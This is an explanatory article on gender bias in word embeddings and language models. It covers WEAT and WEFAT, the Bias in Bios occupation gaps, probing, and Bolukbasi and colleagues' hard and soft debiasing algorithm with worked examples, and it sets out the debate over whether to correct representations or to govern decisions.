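# Does removing bias from embeddings change what a model does, or only its internal representations?

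## What embeddings are and what debiasing them could change

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. Computers learn these vectors from large collections of text, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors, and most modern language software builds on them. Because people wrote the text, the vectors carry social stereotypes along with ordinary meaning. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in embeddings learned from news articles, the occupation closest to "computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" is "homemaker" (recounted in Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Researchers have since proposed many ways to remove such stereotypes from the vectors. Debiasing can mean any step intended to reduce social bias, but here it means changing the vectors unless the text says otherwise. Researchers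 still disagree about whether such a change affects what a working system has learned about men and women, how it treats them, both, or neither.

### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

The idea behind embeddings comes from linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar company. The crudest way to exploit this is to count. Take every occurrence of a word in a large body of text, look at the four words on either side, and tally them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example from Wikipedia, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. For "digital" the same three counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5, 3,982 and 3,325. Each row of counts is already a vector. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

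$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The dot product $v\cdot w$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths $|v|$ and $|w|$ gives the cosine, which keeps frequent words from looking similar to everything. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The pair "digital" and "information" has a cosine of 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" has a cosine of 0.018.

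Count vectors are as long as the vocabulary and consist mostly of zeros. A family of programs called word2vec, popular since 2013, produces short vectors instead, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Training starts from random vectors and a yes-or-no prediction task: does the word $c$ really occur near the word $w$? The predicted probability is

$$P(+\mid w,c)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-c\cdot w)}$$

which is high when the two vectors have a large dot product. For every true pair in the text, such as "apricot" and "jam", the algorithm draws a few random words, such as "Tolstoy", to make false pairs. Each training step then moves the vector for "apricot" a little closer to the one for "jam" and a little further from the one for "Tolstoy". Nobody needs the predictions afterwards. The vectors are the product.

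GloVe, the other method that recurs in this literature, works from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities across the whole text. Both methods learn only from which words occur together, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) bases its mathematical account of the vectors on this fact. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", training encodes that imbalance in the vector for "nurse" the same way it encodes the fact that nurses work in hospitals, with no step that distinguishes the two.

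Word2vec and GloVe give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, starts with a similar vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes it through a stack of layers. The stack has from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the same textbook's chapter *Transformers*. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens and outputs a new vector, called a hidden state or activation. The "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share one vector in GloVe but have different hidden states in a language model.

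An engineer can debias static embeddings by editing the table that stores them once. A model computes hidden states anew for every sentence, so the engineer has to choose a layer at which to intervene, and the later layers then compute with whatever information remains.

### Properties as directions

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a difference vector, and adding that to the vector for "king" gives a point near "queen". If roughly the same difference connects many such pairs, then gender corresponds to a direction in the vector space, and words can be placed along it from male to female. Researchers measure a word's position by taking the dot product of its vector with $\overrightarrow{he}-\overrightarrow{she}$. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) describes this projection as the definition of gender bias shared by the first debiasing methods.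 The best known of these methods sets the projection to zero for every word that is not gendered by meaning.

The gender direction seems to come from more than the gendered word pairs themselves, so removing those pairs from the training text probably wouldn't eliminate it. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that the king–queen pattern persists even when the training text no longer contains any of the word pairs that make up the relation. The paper explains this with a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes that jointly determine which words occur together. On that account, gender affects the statistics of a large part of the vocabulary.

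The arithmetic also works less well than the famous example suggests. The vector nearest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is usually one of the three input words or a variant of it, so programs have to exclude those to get "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe solved 75% of the items on one set of analogy tests and under 30% on a larger one. They distinguish the weak claim that some properties are represented as directions from the strong claim that all of them are. The strong claim has clear counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Gender is one of the better-supported examples of a direction, in both language models and word embeddings.

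Even for gender, calling a property "a direction" has more than one meaning. It can mean that a simple classifier can read the property from the embedding vector, or that adding another vector to the embedding changes the property. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory connecting these meanings covers only a model's last layer. In other layers, a direction that works well for reading gender may not be the right one to edit.

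Gender also covers more than one property. One research team in the survey tested whether "king" can become "queen"; another studied how a model continues a sentence about a nurse. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark of gender knowledge and gender bias, calls the two kinds factual and stereotypical gender. Factual gender is part of what a word means, as in "sister" or "king", while stereotypical gender is a social association, as in "nurse" or "pilot". Someone trying to remove gender bias normally wants to remove stereotypical gender and keep factual gender.

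### Measuring bias in the vectors

An intrinsic measure computes a bias score from the vectors, without testing the system on a task. The standard one is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts, but used cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

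The test needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. In one of the original experiments the targets are eight male and eight female first names, and the attributes are eight career words ("salary", "office") and eight family words ("wedding", "home"). Each target word $w$ gets an association score:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

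Suppose, to invent some numbers, that "Amy" has an average cosine of 0.10 with the career words and 0.25 with the family words. Its score is then −0.15, which places it on the family side. The test statistic is the total score of the names in $X$ minus the total score of the names in $Y$.

To see whether the result could be an accident, the test divides the same sixteen names into two groups of eight in every possible way, 12,870 in all, and takes the share of divisions with a larger statistic than the real one. That share is the p-value. The size of the bias is a separate figure, the effect size:

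$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The effect size expresses the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. Its maximum is 2.0, reached when all the male names share one score and all the female names share another. With GloVe vectors, it was 1.81 for male and female names compared on career and family words, and 1.50 for flowers and insects compared on pleasant and unpleasant words. Scores like these track prejudices that psychologists have measured in people, but the "subjects" of the test are words, so the p-value does not measure how many people hold an association.

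Hidden states need an adapted test, because the same word has a different vector in each sentence. One adaptation, CEAT, combines the results from different sentences into a single effect size.

### Measuring bias in decisions

An extrinsic measure is based on what a system does on a task. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) formally defines an intrinsic score as a function of the vectors and the group labels, and an extrinsic score as one that also uses the system's outputs and the correct answers.

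The running example is predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) uses 397,340 English biographies from the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cover 28 occupations, of which the most common is professor (118,400 biographies) and the least common is rapper (1,406). The first sentence of each biography, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", gives the correct occupation. The classifier sees only the rest, such as where she studied and what she has worked on. The dataset labels each person as either male or female, based on the pronouns in the text.

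For an occupation $y$ and a gender $g$, the true positive rate is the share of people of that gender in that occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. The gap is the difference between women's rate and men's:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}=P(\hat Y=y\mid G=g,\,Y=y)$$

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{y}=\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{female},y}-\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{male},y}$$

Here $Y$ is the person's real occupation, $\hat Y$ the predicted one and $G$ the gender. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the field really has. Across occupations, the larger the share of women in a job, the more the gap favoured women, with a correlation of 0.85.

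Orgad and colleagues summarise the 28 gaps in two ways. The sum of the absolute gaps shows how differently the system treats women and men overall. The correlation just mentioned shows whether the gaps follow the existing division of labour, regardless of their size. A method that halved every gap would halve the sum but leave the correlation unchanged, so it matters which measure a claim of success is based on.

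The surgeon figures come from a classifier that used no embeddings, only a list of which words each biography contained. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave a classifier averaged word embeddings instead, the correlation was 0.86, practically the same. A classifier can evidently learn the pattern from the biographies it trains on, and removing all bias from the embeddings would not change those biographies.

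### Reading a property out with a probe

Most of the later experiments rely on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's vectors. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the method. Researchers run a set of texts through the model, store the vectors from one layer, and label each vector with the property of interest, such as the gender of the person in a biography. They then train the probe on some of the labelled vectors and test it on the rest, without changing the model itself. The probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label. Many researchers use linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries. More flexible probes find more information, but they may also memorise their training data. Instead of accuracy, Orgad and colleagues measure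 extractability, or how easily the property can be recovered, by testing how much the vectors help compress the list of gender labels. Because the probe is trained separately from the model, a successful probe doesn't show whether the model itself uses the information the probe found.

### Three questions in place of one

Whether debiasing "works" can mean at least three things: whether the information is still in the vectors, whether the model uses it to make decisions, and whether the model can still answer factual questions that need it. Information that is gone from all of a model's vectors can't influence its decisions or help it answer correctly, but information that remains may do both, either or neither.

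A debiasing method can reduce its own bias score to zero while most of the information it targets remains present in the embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg studied word vectors from which the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. They selected the 5,000 words that had been most biased before debiasing, half male and half female, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It predicted the original gender bias of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% on the original vectors.

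A model does not necessarily use all the information that a probe can read from its vectors. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) shows this clearly with grammar rather than gender. It studied BERT, a language model that fills in words from their context. From the vectors that feed BERT's word predictions, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase; always giving the same answer would have scored 59%. Removing that information from the vectors left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%. Removing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), which a probe could read with 92% accuracy, reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. This suggests that, at that point in the model, BERT's predictions relied on parts of speech but not on information about where phrases begin.

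A model's decisions can also change while its vectors still contain information about gender. Orgad and colleagues trained a language model on the occupation task using data with equal numbers of women and men in each job. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women dropped from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained about as easy to extract from the model's vectors as before.

Debiasing can also damage a model's factual knowledge of gender. A model that completes "The sister is nice, isn't…" with "she" is using the meaning of "sister", whereas completing "The nurse is nice, isn't…" with "she" reflects a stereotype. Veloso and Schütze identified the neurons that contribute most to the stereotyped predictions of two language models, Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b, and switched them off. The models also became much worse at the sentences about sisters. Scores on some bias tests still improved,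 because a model that can no longer distinguish gender at all also produces fewer stereotypes.

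## The case for correcting the representation

The first well-known debiasing method already tried to avoid the kind of damage that made two language models worse at sentences about sisters. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) wanted to make "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she" and to stop gender from influencing which neutral words lie near each other. They also wanted to keep "father" closer to "man" than to "woman", and football words near other football words. They planned to do all this in the vectors, before anyone built a system on them.

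### One embedding, many systems

The argument starts from the fact that most developers download a ready-made embedding instead of training their own. A popular choice in 2016 was the Google News embedding, which has a vector of 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. Researchers had used such vectors to rank documents, judge the sentiment of a text and parse CVs. If the vectors carry a stereotype, all of these systems start out with it, and correcting the vectors once reaches every system that uses them.

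Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a web search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 student pages that were nearly identical except for the names. An embedding improves the search by linking "PhD student" to "graduate research assistant". But it also places computing terms closer to "John" than to "Mary", so John's page would rank above an otherwise identical page of Mary's. The search engine would make women, who are already scarce in the field, harder to find, which is what Bolukbasi and colleagues mean by amplifying a bias. The example was hypothetical. *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), a workshop version of the work, acknowledges that they did not know whether any major search engine used embeddings.

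Deleting the names would not be enough, because "computer programmer" is also closer to "baseball" than to "gymnastics", as Adam Kalai, one of the five researchers, explained on the blog of the Social Media Collective. He added that people who try to ignore their own associations when hiring face "a constant uphill battle", whereas a programmer can remove an association from an embedding once. The researchers also couldn't retrain the vectors on better text, since the 100 billion words of news used to train them were not public. ConceptNet, a project that publishes its own word vectors, builds a debiasing step into them because its developers can't know what others will use them for.

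Training can also exaggerate the stereotypes in the text. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, compared the gender association of words in Wikipedia with their association in word2vec vectors trained on it, measuring both on the same scale. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors (negative means female). The average strength for 68 stereotyped words rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while 200 randomly chosen neutral words barely changed. So some of the bias that a correction removes was added by training. But training also exaggerated the gender association of words like "queen", so exaggeration alone does not show that an association is a stereotype.

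Wilson and Caliskan (2024) have since tested a version of the search example in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They put different names on otherwise identical resumes and used three modern text-embedding models to rank them by cosine similarity to real job descriptions. The rankings significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. Correcting the embeddings can help most in this kind of system, because the ranking is computed directly from them with no later training stage.

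"Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the disparities in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. Using the same data, they had one of the models pick the top 50 from resumes with White men's and Black men's names. On average, the less favoured group's selection rate was 76% of the other's. This ratio fell below 80%, a common rule of thumb for discrimination, in 55% of the searches, but below two-thirds in only 21%, so how often the system counts as discriminating depends heavily on the threshold.

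Pre-trained embeddings are reused as often as ever, and they still encode gender. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine ready-made embeddings, including GloVe and two from OpenAI, on synthetic job applications. A classifier identified the applicant's gender from each embedding with at least 96.9% accuracy. Accuracy was still between 74.5% and 80.2% after the researchers removed names, pronouns and titles from the biographies.

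The claim that one correction serves every use is weaker, because each embedding would need its own. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used four models to rank resumes, and found that one most often ranked White women highest and another White men. Typos and lost line breaks sometimes changed the rankings as much as a different name did, and removing gender would not fix that. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) studied systems where an embedding retrieves documents for a language model to answer from, and found that a neutral embedding isn't necessarily the best one. Biasing the embedding in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the language model and the task, could be a better way to make the whole system fair.

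### Direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues defined two intrinsic measures. Both need a gender direction $g$, a vector of length 1. Direct bias is the average overlap between $g$ and the words in a set $N$ that ought to be neutral:

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strictly the measure treats bias. With $c=1$, a word counts in proportion to its overlap, and 327 occupation words in the Google News embedding scored 0.08. Setting $c=0$ counts any overlap as full bias, which might suit college admissions, where even a slight preference is unacceptable.

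Indirect bias concerns two neutral words that are similar because both lean the same way. To measure it, split each word vector into a gender part $w_g=(w\cdot g)\,g$ and a remainder $w_\perp=w-w_g$, and ask what share of the similarity disappears along with the gender part:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{|w_\perp|\,|v_\perp|}}{w\cdot v}$$

"Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by this measure gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". The figure for "pitcher" and "softball" is −1%, as one would hope, since pitcher is a position in softball.

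### The algorithm

**Finding the direction.** One pair of words is a poor guide to gender, because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, so the algorithm uses ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". It subtracts each pair's average vector from the vectors of both words, then takes the direction along which the results vary most, their first principal component, as $g$. This direction explained much more of the variation than any other.

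**Neutralising.** Every word that should carry no gender loses its gender part, and the algorithm then stretches the remainder back to length 1:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w-w_g}{|w-w_g|}$$

Suppose an invented embedding has three coordinates and its gender direction is $g=(1,0,0)$, with male words on the positive side. Let "nurse" be $(-0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and "engineer" be $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$. The second coordinate might stand for medicine and the third for technology. Neutralising sets the first coordinate to zero, leaving $(0,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0,\,0.8)$, and dividing by the length 0.8 gives $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The direct bias of the two words falls from 0.6 to 0. Their similarity rises from −0.36 to 0, because only the gender coordinate made it negative.

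**Equalising.** Neutralising is not enough if "he" and "she" differ in other ways too. Suppose "he" is $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$ and "she" is $(-0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$, so that "he" also leans towards technology and "she" towards medicine. The neutralised "nurse" then still has a similarity of 0.6 with "she" and 0 with "he". Equalising gives both members of a pair the same non-gender part and places them symmetrically on either side of it. If $\mu$ is the pair's average and $\nu=\mu-\mu_g$ is that average without its gender part, each member becomes

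$$w\;\leftarrow\;\nu+\sqrt{1-|\nu|^2}\;\frac{w_g-\mu_g}{|w_g-\mu_g|}$$

In the example, $\nu=(0,\,0.3,\,0.3)$ and the square root is about 0.906, so "he" becomes $(0.906,\,0.3,\,0.3)$ and "she" becomes $(-0.906,\,0.3,\,0.3)$. The two words now differ only along $g$. Neutral words have no component along $g$, so each one is equally similar to "he" and "she".

| Similarity (dot product) | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
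|---|---|---|---|
| nurse and she | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| nurse and he | −0.48 | 0 | 0.30 |
| engineer and she | −0.48 | 0 | 0.30 |
| engineer and he | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| nurse and engineer | −0.36 | 0 | 0 |

The method does not neutralise words like "grandmother", so they keep their gender, but it can still equalise them. In the original vectors, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". After debiasing, it is equally close to both, and "grandmother" still relates to "she" as "grandfather" does to "he".

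The method has some theory behind it as well. Word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a large table $M$ of co-occurrence statistics, in which the entry for words $w$ and $x$ is the dot product of $w$'s vector with a second, "context" vector for $x$. Ethayarajh and colleagues call $w$ unbiased with respect to a pair such as "he" and "she" if its two entries are equal. If the compression loses nothing and context vectors are proportional to word vectors, then

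$$M_{w,\text{he}}-M_{w,\text{she}}=\lambda\; w\cdot(\overrightarrow{he}-\overrightarrow{she})$$

for some constant $\lambda$. Removing the component of $w$ along $\overrightarrow{he}-\overrightarrow{she}$ makes the right-hand side zero. The result is the vector that training would have produced from a text in which $w$ had the same association with both words. This is probably the best theoretical argument for editing vectors, but it doesn't quite cover the 2016 algorithm, which first scales all vectors to length 1 and merges ten pairs into one direction. It also guarantees nothing about other pairs. A word can be neutral between "man" and "woman" but not between "policeman" and "policewoman", which may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still recover the original bias of most words.

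### What the evaluation measured

Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 word pairs that best complete "she is to he as…" and showed each pair to ten crowd workers in the United States. Before debiasing, most workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs, such as "sewing" and "carpentry". After neutralising and equalising, this fell to 6%, while the number of pairs they considered appropriate stayed about the same. The original embedding completes "he is to doctor as she is to…" with "nurse", and the corrected one completes it with "physician".

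Part of this improvement was inevitable. The program scores a pair of words by how closely the difference between them aligns with the difference between "she" and "he", which lies exactly along $g$ after equalising. Neutralised words have no component along $g$, so a pair of them, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", scores zero and the program can no longer propose it. Only pairs with at least one word that was not neutralised can get a non-zero score, and all nine pairs that a majority still found stereotyped, among them "hostess" and "bartender", contain a word from the researchers' hand-made list of gendered words. The crowd's judgements show that the algorithm did what it was designed to do, but they are weak evidence that it did anything more.

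To check for damage, the researchers ran two standard tests of whether related words have similar vectors (RG and WS) and one analogy test. They used the 26,377 common words on which they had developed the method. Higher scores are better:

| Embedding | RG | WS | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

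Hard debiasing is the procedure just described, and soft debiasing is a milder alternative. Neither noticeably reduced performance on these tests, and results were similar for the full three-million-word embedding.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" gives only examples for indirect bias, because there were no correct answers to compare with. Before hard debiasing, the occupations nearest the softball end of the line from football to softball were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Afterward they were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". The second list is better, although "bookkeeper" has no obvious connection to softball.

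None of these tests involved a decision, since the researchers didn't rank any web pages or train a classifier on the corrected vectors. Their claim in the abstract that the embeddings "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias" was therefore a prediction. It is most plausible for a system that ranks directly by similarity, and least plausible for a classifier that can relearn the stereotype from its own training data.

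### Keeping "grandmother" while changing "nurse"

The gender direction cannot by itself separate words that are gendered by definition from words that are gendered by stereotype. When Bolukbasi and colleagues guessed a word's gender by whether it was closer to "she" or "he", they were right for 92% of the words that crowd workers had listed as gendered by definition and 89% of those listed as stereotypes. Their method therefore relies on a separate list of words to leave unchanged.

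The year before, the historian Ben Schmidt had independently removed gender from a whole embedding, without sparing gendered words. In *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015), he trained vectors on about 14 million student reviews of professors and took the differences between "he" and "she" and between "man" and "woman" out of every word. "He" became the nearest neighbour of "she", and "guy" rose from 1,826th place to about sixth. This helped him explore how students might talk about professors if language had no gender, but a system that has to work out whom "she" refers to could hardly use such vectors. Sparing gendered words was thus already an attempt to remove stereotypes while keeping knowledge.

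To build the list of gendered words, the researchers started with words whose dictionary definitions mention terms like "female" or "brother" and picked 218 clearly gendered ones by hand. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral, so they left clothing words off the list. A classifier trained on these choices then extended the list to 6,449 words across the full embedding.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the extension went badly. The longer list included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". They checked which of the old analogies survived, rather than generating new ones. Among strongly gendered analogies, only 16.5% of the appropriate ones survived, compared with 80.0% of the stereotyped ones, the reverse of what was intended. They then kept the same projection but neutralised a word only if it lay more along a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor"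 and "midwife", than along the ordinary gender direction. That preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The choice of words evidently matters as much as the geometry. Some words are also hard to classify. *OSCaR* (2020), which proposes a gentler correction, warns that projection can weaken the link between "pregnant" and "female", and the hand-made list includes "maternity" and "menopause" but not "pregnant".

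Equalising has a cost of its own. People "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and equalising the pair erases that difference. The soft variant is meant for such cases. It looks for a single linear transformation $T$ of the whole embedding that minimises

$$\|(TW)^{\top}(TW)-W^{\top}W\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|(TN)^{\top}(TB)\|_F^2$$

Here $W$ holds all the word vectors, $N$ the neutral ones and $B$ the gender direction, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first term grows when similarities between words change, and the second when neutral words overlap with the gender direction. The weight $\lambda$ (not the constant in the proof above) sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. A very large $\lambda$ removes the gender part of neutral words completely, as neutralising does. The researchers used 0.2.

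Suppose, for simplicity, that the best $T$ halves the gender coordinate. "Nurse" then moves from $(-0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ to $(-0.3,\,0.8,\,0)$, or about $(-0.35,\,0.94,\,0)$ after rescaling to length 1, and still leans female. Since $T$ applies to every word, "grandmother" loses some of its gender too. In the crowd workers' test, the soft variant removed fewer stereotypes than the hard one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended that developers "err on the side of neutrality" and use the debiased vectors wherever possible. They conceded that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" might capture useful statistics in some applications. Critics who say debiasing blinds the model to useful information would make this point much more strongly.

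## The case for keeping the knowledge and governing the action

About a month after Bolukbasi and colleagues released their method, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), who had devised WEAT, objected to the whole approach. Their objection appears in the August 2016 draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, under the heading "Awareness is better than blindness". (Aylin Caliskan then published as Caliskan-Islam.) They think of AI as perception followed by action. On this view, debiasing an embedding changes how a system perceives the world but not how it acts on those perceptions, so the system ends up with an incomplete picture. They call this "fairness through blindness". They accept that blindness has its uses but would prefer a system that knows about stereotypes and has explicit instructions not to act on them.

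### Prejudice and fact in the same vectors

Their first premise is that prejudices and ordinary knowledge get into the vectors in the same way. To show this, they repeated a series of Implicit Association Tests with words in place of people. They picked tests of general social attitudes for which word lists already existed, and used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The fullest results are in the version that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in *Science* in 2017, which also covers the Google News word2vec vectors. These are the effect sizes:

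| Comparison | People | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments and weapons; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American and African American names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male and female names; career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths and arts; male and female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
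| Science and arts; male and female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical illness; temporary and permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young and old people's names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The figures for people come from reaction times, so only their direction can be compared with the other figures. With GloVe, every test came out in the same direction as in people. The 2016 draft reported large and significant effects for word2vec on every test, but the published supplement shows that the age test failed and the effect for race was less than half as large. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that the names were too rare in the smaller news collection. Even so, most of the associations appear in both embeddings, and the arithmetic that places flowers near pleasant words also places white people's names there.

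An association can match a human prejudice and still reflect a fact. For this they devised a second test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which takes a set of words $W$ and some real-world quantity $p_w$ for each word, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. Each word gets the score

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

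Here $A$ contains eight female words, such as "she" and "sister", and $B$ eight male ones, such as "he" and "brother". The numerator is the same as in WEAT. The denominator measures how much the word's similarity varies across all sixteen gender words. In an invented example, "nurse" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the female words and 0.20 with the male ones, and the sixteen cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, so its score is 0.10/0.08 = 1.25. A linear regression tests whether the scores predict $p_w$.

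For 50 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in 2015 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The vectors covered only single words, so the researchers merged categories like "chemical engineer" into "engineer" and dropped those they couldn't merge. For 50 names used by both men and women, such as Kelly and Jamie, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

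A correlation of 0.90 means that a straight line through the scores accounts for about 81% of the variation in women's share. But fitting that line requires real employment figures, so the vectors alone give only a rough ordering of occupations. On Language Log's *The new AI is so lifelike it's prejudiced!* (2016), a reader asked whether the program was prejudiced or knew the facts about jobs. Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, answered "Neither one", since the program has only statistics about which words occur together. That is true, but those statistics are still useful for estimating who does which job.

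The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues would remove this particular signal. Neutralising the 50 occupations and equalising the eight pairs of gender words makes the numerator zero for all 50 occupations, which leaves nothing to correlate with the employment figures. A probe might still find the information elsewhere in the vectors.

The draft also makes a much stronger claim, that "bias is identical to meaning", so any debiasing must damage meaning. Narayanan repeated it in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language corpora* (2016). In the comments, Hal Daumé III objected that "male" may be correlated with "doctor" but isn't part of what the word means, and he suspected that the claim was circular. Bryson conceded that "maybe it's going too far to say that all bias is meaning", but explained that by a word's meaning she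 meant the expectations people have about its use. Under that definition, removing any association harms meaning, so the claim is little help to an engineer trying to predict whether a system will work worse. Caliskan and colleagues did not debias any vectors to measure the damage. Bolukbasi and colleagues had done so, and their benchmark scores barely changed, but those benchmarks did not test whether the vectors could still predict who works in which job.

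### The same association in two uses

Their best example of why one correction cannot suit everyone involves two tasks. A system that judges job applicants should not use the link between "nurse" and "she", but a historian who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether mostly men or women did a job needs that link. Whoever publishes the embedding does not know which task people will use it for.

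Ideas of what counts as prejudice also differ between cultures and change over time. The draft notes that people with mental illnesses face more stigma than people with physical ones, and raises the question of who should decide whether to correct this in the vectors. In the *Science* version's test, words like "gloomy" and "depressed" were closer to words like "temporary" than words like "influenza" and "cancer" were. It's hard to say whether that is a prejudice, a fact about illness or a fact about the chosen words.

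Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved something similar for representations of people in general. For any rule that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a possible pool of applicants made up of people from one group whom it accepts and people from the other whom it rejects. So no representation that allows such a rule can guarantee equal acceptance rates for every pool.

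Their main theorem concerns two tasks with the same pool of people and uses a stricter standard, equal error rates for both groups. Suppose a representation can be used to identify perfectly who is qualified as a nurse and who is qualified as a surgeon. Someone could then use the nurse classifier to select surgeons, and would wrongly accept more women than men. Outside special cases, such as when both groups have equal shares of qualified people, a representation can't be perfectly informative for both tasks and also rule out unfair use.

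These theorems concern guarantees against every possible classifier, so they do not show that debiasing is useless. *Fair Representation* (2021) derives approximate guarantees for tasks that the designer doesn't know in advance, but there is a trade-off between how fair a representation is and how well it distinguishes people.

Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, turned the point about use into a philosophical argument. They distinguish descriptive accuracy (reflecting how people use language) from normative correctness (reflecting how people ought to use it). Speech recognition software must transcribe "a proper wife should be as obedient as a slave" word for word if someone says it, but a chatbot asked how obedient a wife should be must never give that answer. Deery and Bailey generally favour controlling bias in the output, but they warn that leaving a bias in may spread it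 further and that removing it may hide evidence of an injustice.

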